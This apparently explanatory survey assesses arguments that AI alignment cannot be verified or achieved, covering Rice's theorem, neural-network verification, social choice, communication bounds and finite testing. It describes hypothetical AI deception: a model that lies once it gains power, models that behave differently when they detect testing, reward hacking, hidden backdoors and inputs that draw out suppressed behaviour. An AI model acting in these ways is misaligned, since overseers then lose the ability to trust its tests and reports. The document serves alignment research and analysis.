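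Most researchers believe both. They also believed two narrower assumptions that were found to be false in October 2026. One was about 3SUM, the problem of deciding whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero. A simple method takes about n² steps, and researchers assumed that no method could lower the exponent. They assumed the same about finding the shortest route between every pair of places in a network of n places, which takes about n³ steps by the usual method. Theorists had used these assumptions to argue that many other problems had no substantially faster solution either.

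*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both. An internal Anthropic model found the proof, and the two authors simplified and strengthened it. The exponent fell from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. Even if each step took no longer than before, the 3SUM improvement would save only about 1% of the steps for a list of a million numbers. The saving would reach half only for lists of more than 10³⁷⁶ numbers.

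| Assumption | What it rules out | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 3SUM hypothesis | Solving 3SUM with an exponent below 2 | False |
| All-pairs shortest paths hypothesis | Finding all shortest routes with an exponent below 3 | False |
| P ≠ NP | A fast method for every problem in NP | Open |
| NP ⊄ BPP | A fast randomised method for every problem in NP | Open |

The refutations show that decades of failed attempts are weaker evidence of impossibility than theorists had thought. They do not strictly make P = NP more likely, because 3SUM and shortest paths were already solvable in polynomial time and only the exponent was in dispute. They also show that refuting an assumption may make no practical difference. A method that solved an NP-hard problem in n¹⁰⁰⁰ steps would prove that P = NP but be useless even for n = 2.

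P versus NP was still open on 3 December 2026, according to Quanta Magazine's *Dual proofs of the longstanding 'VP versus VNP' conjecture*. Aaronson wrote in November that he now felt a proof of P ≠ NP was "not far". Fortnow (2026), in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown*, also believes that P ≠ NP but does not expect to live to see a proof, whether by a person or a machine. A proof would not make the argument about Dr Ingenia sound, because the argument would still need the stronger conjecture about randomised methods and would still be about arbitrary patterns.

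Guerzhoy adds an argument from evolution. The Earth is a physical system, and it produced creatures that talk. If no physical process could do this in a feasible time unless P = NP, then either P = NP or something extremely unlikely happened here. He thinks it would be more reasonable to doubt that P ≠ NP, although it would surely be easier to doubt the premise that no physical process could do it. His argument defeats the claim that no physical process could efficiently produce a mind, but van Rooij's team could answer that their own claim survives because evolution did not learn from a sample of human behaviour.

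### Minds without equations

Landgrebe and Smith's argument does not rely on a conjecture about complexity, but it is not backed by a theorem about minds either. They claim that mathematics cannot adequately model a complex system such as the brain, and that machine intelligence can be engineered only by emulating the brain in software. The first claim rules out machine intelligence only if the second is true. In *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, Rapaport (2023) disputes both claims as they appear in their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*.

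Rapaport's main objection is that when Landgrebe and Smith call such a model mathematically impossible, they could mean either that no known mathematics can do the job or that no mathematics ever could. Their conclusion needs the second meaning, but he finds evidence only for the first, and their book often refers to "existing" or "known" kinds of model. Turing proved that no program can solve the halting problem by showing that assuming one does leads to a contradiction. Landgrebe and Smith offer no comparable proof. They argue that the necessary advance would have to go further than the invention of calculus, and that leading physicists have ruled it out. Rapaport replies that our hunter-gatherer ancestors could not have imagined calculus either.

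Rapaport also denies that machine intelligence requires emulating the brain. Emulating something means copying how it works in detail, while simulating it, in his sense, means only getting the same results. Two programs, for example, can sort a list into the same order by different steps. An AI system needs only the results, and only to a standard within the range of human ability. Landgrebe and Smith want self-driving cars to be as reliable as a mathematical proof, but no human driver is. Rapaport thinks it is enough for the cars to have fewer serious accidents than people do. He adds that a useful model has to leave out most of the world, because a thinker that took everything into account could never act, which was the trouble with Dennett's robots.

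In their 2026 paper, Landgrebe and Smith also answer the objection that the brain is a physical system and a computer can in principle simulate any physical system. The physicist David Deutsch proposed a principle of this kind for quantum computers in 1985. They reply that the principle is a conjecture, and that using it would require the exact state of about 10²⁶ particles, which nobody could measure. An exact simulation of one brain would also reproduce only one of the many courses its life could take.

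The point about measurement is right, and it means that Deutsch's principle gives engineers no practical way to build a mind. But Landgrebe and Smith claim that we can never obtain the brain's equations and starting state, and they explicitly do not claim that its behaviour would be uncomputable if we knew them. Their claim is about what people can find out, so it is much closer to Rapaport's first meaning than to the halting problem. It also matters less than it might seem, because people trained language models without first writing down the equations of English.

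They accept that language models are partial models of a complex system, so the question is how good a partial model can get. In their paper, dated 9 October 2026, they predict that machines will be unable to cope with token sequences that were not in their training material. Less than two months later, Claude settled the invariant subspace problem with a counterexample, using a proof that nobody had written before.

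They could answer that mathematics is orderly, unlike the shifting, open-ended situations that people deal with every day. They think the brain handles those situations without preparation, and they call this ability intelligence. They are also strict materialists, so they agree that at least one physical system has it. To show that no machine could have it, they would have to identify something about brains that engineers can never reproduce by any means. The difficulty of writing equations for a brain does not show that such a thing exists. They also make a more modest claim, that a learning system cannot stay reliable while the world keeps changing. They are confident of this but have not proved it.

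## Does computability theory show that alignment cannot be verified?

Landgrebe and Smith doubt that a learning system can stay reliable while the world changes. Other writers claim that nobody could ever verify, by proof or by test, that an AI system is aligned, meaning that it reliably pursues what its developers, users or people at large intend. They rely on theorems about computer programs that Alan Turing proved in 1936 and Henry Rice in 1953. The theorems are correct, so the dispute is about what they imply for verification.

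### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

Some programs stop and others run forever. Turing proved that no program can tell which is which in every case:

1. Suppose there is a program H that takes any program and any input, and always correctly outputs "halts" or "runs forever".
2. Write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when given its own text as input.
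3. If H outputs "halts", D goes into an endless loop. If H outputs "runs forever", D stops.
4. Now run D on its own text. If H outputs "halts", D runs forever, and if H outputs "runs forever", D halts.
5. H is wrong about D either way, so there is no such program as H.

Rice extended this to almost any question about what programs do. His theorem covers every property that depends only on a program's outputs for its inputs and that some programs have and others lack. No program can correctly decide, for all programs, whether they have such a property. One example is whether a program ever prints the letter X. The theorem does not cover questions about how a program is written, such as whether its text is shorter than a hundred lines.

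### A perfect harm checker

*Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca et al., 2016) applied this reasoning to AI. Suppose a checker could always tell whether a program will ever harm people. Take any program T and any input, and write a new program that runs T on that input in a sealed simulation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful. The new program causes harm if and only if T halts on that input. The checker could therefore be used to tell whether any program halts, which Turing showed no program can do.

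*The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023) gives a version of the proof for language models, in which a program writes a peaceful sentence for each step that T takes and a sentence advocating violence if T halts. The proof doesn't depend on the output being harmful, so the same argument rules out a perfect checker for whether a program will ever print "banana".

Every checker will therefore fail on some programs, by giving a wrong answer or no answer. But a checker can still be right about every program that anyone wants to run, and output "don't know" for the rest. Roman Yampolskiy, who doubts that people can control advanced AI, notes in *On Controllability of AI* (2020) that Alfonseca's team proved their result "only for arbitrary programs".

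Here is a program for a water heater that must never go above 60°C:

1. Read the temperature requested.
2. If it is above 60°C, replace it with 60°C.
3. Set the heater to that temperature.
4. Go back to step 1.

Only step 3 changes the heater's setting, and step 2 ensures that the number is at most 60 by then. So the program never sets the heater above 60°C, even though it runs forever and accepts an unlimited series of requests. The proof would still work if the requests came from a language model that nobody understood.

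The theorem doesn't show that aligned systems cannot exist either, since a system can have a property even if no general method can determine which systems have it. People often miss this. In 2026 Hector Zenil and colleagues argued in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* that any AI system expressive enough for general intelligence will behave in undecidable and unpredictable ways. ScienceBlog's *Why Perfect AI Alignment Is Mathematically Impossible* concluded that if they are right, researchers who think alignment is achievable in principle are pursuing something impossible. But the water in the water heater would stay below the limit however unpredictable its language model was.

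### Building from parts that always halt

In *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (2025), Melo, Máximo and colleagues accept the theorem and conclude that developers should stop trying to verify arbitrary systems after building them. They propose starting from a few parts that provably have the desired property and combining them only in ways that preserve it, so that every system built this way has the property too.

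The paper's main example of such a property is halting. A neural network with a fixed number of layers performs a fixed number of additions, multiplications and other simple operations, so it always halts. If its inputs have a fixed length of L bits, you could in principle verify the network by trying all 2ᴸ possible inputs.

Melo and colleagues also write that once a system is sure to halt, its other properties become decidable, but that is true only if its inputs are limited as well. Consider a program that takes any whole number n, runs another program T for n steps, and does the forbidden thing if T has halted by then. This program always halts, but it is safe for every n exactly when T never halts, so a perfect checker for such programs would again solve the halting problem.

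When the input length is fixed, the difficulty is the number of inputs. A language model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens has 10¹⁰⁰ possible 20-token prompts. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) makes the same point about black-box verifiers, which in the worst case must try every input. Avoiding this exhaustive search requires finding structure in the inputs or the model that lets one proof cover many cases.

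Melo and colleagues therefore prefer a filter. A second program, the judge, checks each output before release and replaces any unacceptable one with a harmless default. This design guarantees that every released output passes the judge's test. Step 2 of the water heater program is such a filter.

For a present-day language model, this would require three things that the water heater gets almost for free:

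- **A correct judge.** Nobody has written an exact rule for whether a piece of text helps someone to make a weapon. Developers use trained classifiers instead, which guarantees only that the classifier approved the output. Melo and colleagues agree that defining the judge is the main practical difficulty.
- **A property that survives combination.** Two operations that halt still halt when one follows the other. But two harmless answers can add up to a harmful set of instructions, so approving each answer separately isn't enough.
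- **A limit on the whole system.** Developers already cap the length of a model's answer. An agent calls the model repeatedly and may start other programs, so the cap has to cover all of them.

The proposal works well for exact limits on what a system can do, such as which files it can open or how much money it can spend. It is much less useful for a goal like being helpful without being manipulative. Melo and colleagues themselves point out that guaranteeing a system will halt makes its alignment decidable but does not make it aligned.

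### Certificates from a finite number of tests

In *No Certificate for Alignment*, Agarwal (2026) argues that no verification procedure can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A procedure is sound if it never certifies a misaligned system, complete if it certifies every aligned one, and tractable if it runs in polynomial time. Any two of these properties are possible together. For instance, a procedure that certifies every system is complete and tractable.

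One half of the argument applies the known results that sound and complete verification is NP-hard for simple neural networks and undecidable for systems that can carry out any computation. Agarwal acknowledges that deployed language models are not in the undecidable group because they have a fixed context length and finite numerical precision.

The other half is that a fast verifier can try only finitely many inputs, so it cannot certify behaviour on infinitely many. Agarwal illustrates this with a system that takes an input between 0 and 1 and outputs 1 if the input is above a fixed number θ, and 0 otherwise. The system counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Systems with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those numbers, so a tester who tries none of these cannot tell the aligned system from the misaligned one.

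But anyone who can read θ can tell immediately. The proof works only if the verifier sees nothing but outputs, and a developer also has the weights. A proof from a system's code or weights can cover infinitely many inputs in a few lines, as the one for the water heater does. So the theorem is a good reason to be cautious about testing, but it doesn't establish a limit on verification in general.

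Agarwal also reports an experiment on a network with two inputs and 32 hidden units. A fast, approximate method could prove the desired property for 49% of the square region of inputs, but not for 64% or more. This limit comes from the method, since an exact check of the whole square would be quick. Each hidden unit switches on or off along a straight line, and 32 lines divide a square into at most 529 pieces. The network's output is linear on each piece, so its lowest value there can be found by checking the corners.

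### Systems that change themselves

In *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, Gumbau Mezquita (2026) argues, in reply to Melo's team, that finiteness does not remove the problem. Checking a safety property of one fixed, finite system is decidable, though in the worst case it is at least as hard as any problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory. Checking the property across all finite configurations is undecidable, by a theorem Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950. Gumbau Mezquita thinks a general AI system needs a guarantee that covers all these configurations because it could turn itself into any of them.

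The paper's main theorem concerns programs that rewrite themselves by a fixed rule. If the rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, then under some technical conditions, no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether its next rewrite will leave its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping that status.

Like Rice's theorem, this result concerns a single test that must work for every program. A developer needs to know only whether one proposed successor is safe, and can inspect its code before running it. Suppose that a system may install a new version only with a proof that it is safe, and cannot alter the program that checks the proofs. If the original version is safe, every later one is too. However, the system must wait for each proof and give up safe improvements that it cannot prove safe. Gumbau Mezquita discusses such schemes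 and concedes that restricting the permitted changes can make the theorem inapplicable, though it also reduces the system's capacity for self-improvement.

Gumbau Mezquita also argues that supervising an AI system with a second one would only move the problem, because a supervisor able to audit a general system would have to be equally general and would need its own supervisor. This argument doesn't hold when the system can supply a proof. Checking a proof is far easier than finding one, so a small, fixed program can check the work of a much more capable one. *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back* (2026) describes software engineers who already work this way. Language models propose proofs that programs are correct, and a proof checker rejects any that fail, so nobody has to trust the model.

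### The alignment trap

*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) gives five separate impossibility arguments about finite systems. The computational one starts from a logical formula and builds a system that is safe on every input if and only if the formula is true under every assignment of its variables. Checking the system is then as hard as checking the formula, a problem in the class coNP. Problems in this class involve confirming that no counterexample exists, and if P ≠ NP, no efficient method can solve the hardest of them.

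Yao defends the demand for near-perfect safety by calculating that a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second and fails once in a billion decisions will fail about every 12 days. That is a good reason to want very low error rates, but the theorem covers only tolerances below the smallest error rate an imperfect system could have. For a system with 100 yes-or-no inputs, with all combinations equally likely, that rate is about one in 10³⁰. At a tolerance of one in a billion, the theorem would apply only to systems with fewer than 30 such inputs, and a computer can check every combination of those. Yao writes that the tolerances required in practice fall inside the intractable region for complex systems, but the region shrinks as systems grow more complex.

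About three billion random tests without a failure would give 95% confidence that the error rate is below one in a billion, if later inputs resemble the tests. Yao answers that a capable, misaligned system would search for the rare cases in which it can do harm. This is a strong reason to require safety on every input. But the theorem's worst case concerns the systems that are hardest to check, and developers do not have to build those. They might still end up with one by accident, or because somebody hid a backdoor in it, and nobody knows how often training produces such systems.

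The geometric argument is weaker. Yao claims that safe networks take up zero volume among all possible settings of the weights, so training would almost never find one. But if a network's outputs stay well within a limit for a bounded range of inputs, they will stay within it after any small enough change to the weights, so such networks take up some volume. In Yao's own simulation, 0.372% of 50,000 random systems, or about 186, met a safety threshold of 1%.

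The results differ in what they assume and in what would get round them:

| Result | Must the verdict be certain? | Must it be right for every system? | Does it need unlimited inputs or memory? | What would get round it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect harm checker | Yes | Yes | Yes | A fixed, finite design |
| Agarwal on finite tests | Yes | Yes | Yes, an open-ended range of inputs | Reading the weights; a new architecture alone would not help |
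| Agarwal on simple networks | Yes | Yes | No | An architecture designed to be easy to check |
| Gumbau Mezquita on self-modification | Yes | Yes | Yes | Restricting the permitted changes |
| Yao on checking safety | Very nearly | Yes | No | An architecture designed to be easy to check |

### Finite but far too large

Every real computer has finite memory, so Turing's theorem does not strictly apply to it. A machine with M bits of memory has at most 2ᴹ states. If it runs without outside input, it must eventually stop or return to an earlier state, and if it returns to one, it will repeat itself forever. You can therefore decide whether it halts by watching it for long enough. But one kilobyte of memory allows about 10²⁴⁶⁶ states, so this method is not usable in practice.

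The same difficulty is more acute for neural networks. Many of them consist of ReLU units, which output the weighted sum of their inputs if it is positive, and zero otherwise. *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (Vorobyov and Ilyushin, 2026) traces the main hardness result to a 2017 paper on a verifier called Reluplex. The proof in that 2017 paper shows that a ReLU network can encode a logic puzzle.

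Let x, y and z each be 1 for true or 0 for false, and take the condition "x or y or z". One ReLU unit is enough to compute

1 − ReLU(1 − x − y − z)

This unit outputs 0 if all three are false and 1 otherwise. With one such unit for each of 50 conditions, a final unit can add up their outputs, and the total reaches 50 only if some assignment meets every condition. Finding out whether the total can reach 50 therefore solves the puzzle, and puzzles of this kind are NP-hard in general. The full proof uses extra units to handle inputs between 0 and 1.

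Networks are hard to check because their units can be on or off in so many combinations. Once you fix which units are on, the network is a linear formula and easy to check, but 300 units have up to 2³⁰⁰ on–off patterns, or about 10⁹⁰. Transformers can be even harder to check. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (2025) proves that for one simplified type, even deciding whether two of them compute the same thing can take memory that grows exponentially with their size.

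Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses several of these theorems to argue that reliable guarantees for open-ended use are generally unattainable. Großmann also grants that the theorems are worst-case results and that some restricted systems may be easy to verify. Researchers therefore have to try verifying a useful network to find out how hard that is.

### What verifiers can do now

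Most current verifiers calculate a range that a network's output cannot leave. Suppose a network has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1. One layer computes their sum and their difference, and the next adds these together. The result is 2x₁, which lies between −2 and 2. The crudest method uses only the ranges of the sum and the difference, each −2 to 2, so it gives the result a range of −4 to 4. It therefore cannot prove that the output stays below 3, although the output never exceeds 2.

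Better methods keep track of how each quantity depends on the original inputs. If the range is still too wide, a complete verifier splits the problem into cases, for example one where a ReLU unit is on and one where it is off. It keeps splitting until it finds a proof or a counterexample, or runs out of time. This can take exponentially long, but often doesn't.

Researchers compare such tools in an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, describe 25 sets of problems, including these:

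| Network | Weights and other parameters | What the tools had to check |
|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | Whether its advice stays acceptable over a range of flight conditions |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | Whether an image keeps its label if each colour value changes by at most 1 on a scale of 0 to 255 |
| VGG-16, an image classifier | 138 million | Whether changes to some or all of 150,528 input values can alter the label |

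The tools attempted problems of these sizes but did not necessarily solve all of them. The organisers gave 10 points for a correct answer and deducted 150 for a wrong one, so a tool was better off giving no answer when its result was uncertain. The team that created the transformer problems had to make those networks shallow and narrow for the tools to have a chance of solving them, and the networks labelled only about 60% of ordinary test images correctly.

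Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) again compare the tools' speed and the size of network they can handle in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. Memory is one obstacle to verifying larger networks. Vorobyov and Ilyushin eased this constraint by splitting a network's weights between two graphics processors, and obtained a complete proof for an image classifier from a set whose networks have 2.5 to 3.8 million parameters.

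GPT-3, released in 2020, had 175 billion parameters, over two million times as many as the largest of those vision transformers. Even a verifier fast enough for such a model would need a precise statement to prove, such as "the label stays the same for every image this close to the original". "The answer does not mislead the user" is too vague. Yao sees a contradiction in using machine learning for tasks whose rules people cannot write down, and then needing those rules to make it safe. But a safety rule doesn't have to describe the whole task. Nobody can write down the rules of good conversation, but a programmer can specify that an assistant must never make a payment without its user's approval, and can prove that the software between the model and the bank enforces this.

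## What other arguments say that alignment or lasting control is impossible?

Rice's theorem and the hardness of checking neural networks are two of many supposed obstacles to safe AI. *Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021) collects more than 40 results from logic, economics, control theory and other fields, and sorts them by what makes each task impossible.

| Kind of limit | Source of the difficulty | Example |
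|---|---|---|
| Deduction | Some truths have no proof in a given system | Rice's theorem |
| Indistinguishability | Different causes can produce exactly the same data | Working out what people want from what they do |
| Induction | Finite experience fits many different theories | Predicting cases unlike any seen so far |
| Trade-offs | Several good properties cannot all hold at once | Arrow's theorem on voting |
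| Intractability | The task needs too much time or memory | Learning some kinds of pattern from examples |

The survey's entries vary a lot in strength, and it marks several as unproven, including Goodhart's law, the maxim that a measure stops being a good one when people aim for it. Yampolskiy's own proof that people cannot control AI relies on orders such as "disobey me", which nobody can carry out. The survey notes that the same proof would show that people cannot control one another or themselves. Brcic and Yampolskiy conclude that a 100% guarantee of safety is impossible, but that probabilistic guarantees are attainable. Other writers draw stronger conclusions from voting theory, the way language models respond to their input, and claims about communication, testing and evolution.

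### Aligning one system to many people

The people who rate a model's answers in posttraining may disagree. Suppose three raters consider how an assistant should respond to a question about a divisive election.

| Rater | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amy | Give both sides | Decline | Take a side |
| Ben | Decline | Take a side | Give both sides |
| Cal | Take a side | Give both sides | Decline |

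Amy and Cal would rather the assistant gave both sides than declined. Amy and Ben would rather it declined than took a side. But Ben and Cal would rather it took a side than gave both sides. Whatever the developer chooses, two of the three raters would prefer another option.

In 1951 the economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this problem is not peculiar to majority voting. If there are at least three options and people may rank them in any order, no rule for combining their rankings meets all four of these conditions:

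- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group ranking does too.
- How the group ranks two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- If the group ranks A above B and B above C, it ranks A above C.
- There is no dictator, a person whose preferences always prevail.

Majority voting fails the third condition. A model needs only an answer, not a full ranking, but *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) notes that a similar theorem holds for rules that pick a single winner.

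Mishra (2023), in *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, applies Arrow's theorem to training on human feedback and concludes that no unique voting rule can align a model democratically. He also uses a theorem by the economist Amartya Sen about private matters. Suppose a developer must decide whether a model may swear at Dan, at Eve or at nobody. Dan hates swearing, but he would rather put up with it himself than let Eve enjoy it. Eve would most like the model to swear at Dan, and would rather it swore at her than at nobody.

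If Dan decides what happens in his own chats and Eve decides what happens in hers, "nobody" ranks above "Dan" and "Eve" ranks above "nobody". But they both prefer "Dan" to "Eve", so every option ranks below another. Sen proved that no rule can always give even two people control over a private matter each and also respect every unanimous preference. Mishra infers that a model trained on feedback will be misaligned with every user in some respect. He recommends that developers build models for particular groups or tasks and publish the voting rules they use.

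Both theorems are sound, but they rule out alignment only if alignment means making one choice for everybody that meets every condition. The developer could let Dan and Eve each choose a setting, and the model would then swear at Eve but not at Dan. Both would have preferred the reverse, but each decides how the model talks in their own chats, which is probably all either can reasonably ask.

When one answer has to serve everyone, a developer can relax one of Arrow's conditions. Arrow's theorem assumes a rule that uses only rankings, so the developer can also ask how strongly people feel. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) shows that, in one common mathematical setting, choosing the model that maximises total welfare is a standard kind of optimisation problem. It also cites evidence that current training can give minorities too little weight.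 Developers can measure and reduce this fault.

A third remedy is to choose the answer partly by chance. In an example of Mishra's, 30% of raters rank three answers A, B, C, 45% rank them B, C, A, and 25% rank them C, A, B. B has the most first choices. If C drops out for having the fewest and its supporters' votes go to A, A wins by 55% to 45%. A maximal lottery instead picks A 50% of the time, B 40% and C 10%. No fixed answer beats it on average. Against A, for instance, the lottery picks B 40% of the time, which loses by 10 percentage points, and C 10% of the time, which wins by 40, so the two cancel out.

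*Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (2025) cites a proof that maximal lotteries are the only probabilistic voting system that satisfies Arrow's conditions. In the paper's simulation with colours, standard training on human feedback settled on one arbitrary colour. A lottery is a fair way to settle matters of taste, though it would be a poor way to decide whether a model helps with a crime.

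These theorems don't depend on language models or learning, and also apply to choosing the temperature in a shared office. They show that "aligned with everyone", like "the will of the people", needs a more careful definition.

### Behaviour that training leaves behind

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) prove in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models* that if training makes an unwanted behaviour rare but does not remove it, some user input will bring it out, provided that the model fits their assumptions and the input can be long enough.

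This argument treats a model as a blend of a well-behaved part and a badly behaved part. Training reduces the weight of the bad part, but an input can shift the balance back, much as evidence changes a belief. The input length that suffices grows only with the logarithm of how rare the bad part is. The same arithmetic applies to a coin. If you think there is a one-in-a-million chance that it has two heads, 20 heads in a row make that about as likely as not, because 2²⁰ is roughly a million. If you had put the chance at one in a billion, 30 heads would have been enough.

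The theorem assumes that the model's weights stay fixed while people use it, that the two parts remain distinguishable, and that the bad part behaves badly after every possible input. The last assumption is the strongest. A language model may contain no part that would keep behaving badly, even though you can divide any model into two parts mathematically and a language model gives nearly every sentence some tiny probability.

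In experiments on one of Meta's Llama 2 chat models, behaviour changed roughly as the theory predicted. Wolf and colleagues used separately trained models as stand-ins for the supposed parts of a real model, which nobody can extract. They also found early signs that training on human feedback makes bad behaviour rarer but easier to distinguish from good behaviour. Because a shorter input is enough to produce bad behaviour when the two are easier to distinguish, they conjecture that the training may partly undo its own benefit.

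Under Wolf's theorem, a better-aligned model takes a longer input to make it misbehave, so limiting input length could help. The theorem would not apply if training removed the bad part of the model completely. It also covers only the model itself, so it doesn't show that the checks developers put around a model must fail, though they can. *Position* (2026), which argues for treating the control of capabilities as a separate goal from alignment, lists three places to limit them: the training data, the model's internal weights and representations, and the deployed system, through checks on inputs, outputs and tool use.

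Another common safeguard is to generate several answers and release the best one. According to Wolf and colleagues, this lengthens the input an attacker needs by only the logarithm of the number of answers. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) finds that the same safeguard is close to the best possible trade-off between improving a model's answers and keeping it similar to the original model. That result concerns average performance, so the safeguard can be nearly optimal for ordinary requests and still fail on the worst input an attacker could choose, which is the case Wolf and colleagues consider.

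Of the five arguments, only this one depends on language models, or at least on models that continue a text in this way. It gives developers a good reason not to rely on training alone.

### The cost of agreeing about everything

People also have to tell a machine what they want. *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi 2026, first released in 2025) calculates how much communication this takes. In his model, N agents, some human and some artificial, have M objectives, such as honesty or privacy. Each objective gives every possible situation a score between 0 and 1. The agents start with different beliefs and exchange messages until, with high probability, their expected scores for each objective differ by at most a small amount ε.

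Nayebi makes this as easy as he can. The agents are perfectly rational, have unlimited computing power and never lie, so if agreement is expensive for them, it should be at least as expensive for real people and machines. He proves that in the worst case the number of bits they must exchange is at least proportional to

M × N² × log(1/ε)

Doubling the number of objectives doubles this minimum, and doubling the number of agents quadruples it. If the constant of proportionality is 1, there are 10 agents, and ε is about one in a thousand, which makes the logarithm 10, then ten objectives require at least 10,000 bits, a little over a kilobyte. A million objectives require at least 125 megabytes, which is less than many people download in a day.

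So this bound becomes prohibitive only if the number of objectives is astronomical, as in Nayebi's case where every situation needs its own objective. A world described by 100 yes-or-no facts has about 10³⁰ situations. He concludes that encoding "all human values" is intractable, but this assumes that human values are that fragmented, which the theorem does not show. People seem to teach their values to children with far fewer examples.

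A second bound covers a natural class of methods in which the agents first reconcile their starting beliefs and each message changes beliefs only moderately. The communication these methods need also grows with the number of situations multiplied by the distance between the starting beliefs. Agents that start with the same beliefs don't need this extra communication. Scott Aaronson had shown in 2005 that such agents can agree with fairly little communication, however many situations there are.

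A model trained on human writing presumably starts much closer to people's beliefs than an arbitrary agent would. A commenter on *From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility*, Nayebi's plain-language summary, argued that if pretraining teaches a model most of what there is to know about human values, people need only point it to the right part of what it has learned. Someone replied that the bound applies at whatever stage the model gets the bits. The commenter agreed, but noted that 30 trillion tokens of text contain about 10¹⁵ bits and that some bits are much easier to get than others. The commenter's argument is stronger in practice, since people wrote most of that text for other reasons.

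Real agents also have limited computing power and have to learn about the world from samples. If one situation in a trillion is dangerous, random sampling will take about a trillion tries to find it. Nayebi infers that in a large enough space, "reward hacking", in which a system scores well without doing what its designers wanted, must occur somewhere. He also calculates that two agents with one objective could take far more computing steps than there are atoms in the universe. That figure is an upper limit for one method, under a demanding standard of rationality, so it doesn't show that every method would take so many.

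He draws three practical lessons:

- Choose a small set of objectives that nearly everyone accepts. A coding assistant has to write working code but does not have to settle questions of ethics.
- Search deliberately for the dangerous situations and test the system there, instead of trying to cover everything evenly.
- Design forms of interaction that exploit the structure of the task.

Nayebi's own candidate for a small set of objectives is corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or be switched off. He divides it into five objectives, in strict order of priority: deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects and, last, doing the task. Doing the task well cannot make up for disabling the switch. In a mathematical model of a person supervising a machine, he proves that a machine with these objectives stays corrigible. One commenter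 objected that the hard part is getting a real AI to have these objectives.

The lower bounds don't depend on any particular design, so they would apply to a committee of people as much as to a group of machines. Committees rarely agree about everything, and they handle this much as Nayebi recommends, by agreeing on a short list of things that matter.

### What finite testing leaves open

Even a short list of objectives is of little use if nobody can tell whether a model has learned them. The philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that nobody can. Arvan (2025), in *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, summarises a longer paper of his as follows:

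1. A language model can face endlessly many situations, so it could have learned any of endlessly many functions.
2. Tests of its behaviour, and studies of its inner workings, cover only a tiny part of those situations.
3. Many functions agree on everything researchers have observed and differ elsewhere.
4. So no amount of testing can reliably show that the model is aligned.

He compares two rules a model might have learned. One is to tell people the truth, and the other is to tell them the truth until it gains power over humanity on 1 January 2026, and then lie. No observation before that date could distinguish the two rules. The date has now passed, but the argument works equally well with any later one. It is a version of Goodman's puzzle about "grue" emeralds.

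To see how much the argument proves, suppose a model can face only ten situations and can act safely or unsafely in each. You test seven, and it acts safely in all of them. Eight functions fit these results, and half of them are unsafe in any given untested situation. If all eight are equally likely, you have learned nothing from the tests about the other three situations. The "no free lunch" theorems in Brcic and Yampolskiy's survey generalise this. No learning method does better than any other when performance is averaged over all possible problems, each equally likely.

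But nobody has reason to think that all functions are equally likely. If they were, we could not infer that a bridge that carried lorries yesterday will carry them today. A language model could not learn grammar from finite text either, because endlessly many rules fit that text and most of them fail on the next sentence. Models do learn grammar, so their training must favour some functions over others. The useful question is which ones, and experiments can help to answer it.

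Arvan's argument would also apply to people. A colleague's long record of honesty also fits the rule "be honest until the bribe is big enough". We trust colleagues anyway, partly because we know a lot about how people behave. Engineers trust a bridge for similar reasons, because they have tested the same kind of steel many times. We have much less experience with language models, and each new one may differ from the last in unexpected ways.

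Models also differ from steel in that they can sometimes detect when researchers are testing them, and may then behave differently. Arvan mentions this but does not need it for his proof. A test that the model detects is not a fair sample of its behaviour, so even many good results may be misleading. This is the most worrying part of his case, but it rests on evidence about how particular models behave, not on the number of functions that fit the data.

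He also dismisses research on models' inner workings too quickly. As with Agarwal's theorem about finite tests, it matters that researchers also have the weights, which determine the one function the model computes. If the model will lie once it gains power, something in the network has to respond to having gained power, though researchers may fail to find it in a large network. Further training can change the function, so they would have to look again after each update.

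A result that Brcic and Yampolskiy attribute to Armstrong and Mindermann is harder to answer in one respect, because more observation of the same kind will not help. Someone who loses at chess may want to win but play badly, or may want to lose and be good at losing, and the moves are the same in both cases. To infer what people want from what they do, a machine therefore needs assumptions about how they make mistakes. People routinely make such assumptions about one another and are often right.

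Arvan recommends treating AI as we treat people, with policing and incentives to behave well. That may be sensible, but it relies on induction too. To deter a machine, you have to predict how it will respond to a threat from how it has responded to a finite number of threats so far. If finite evidence could never support a prediction about an AI system, his remedy would fail along with the tests. Although he writes about language models, his argument applies to anything we know only by observing it.

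### Machines that sustain themselves

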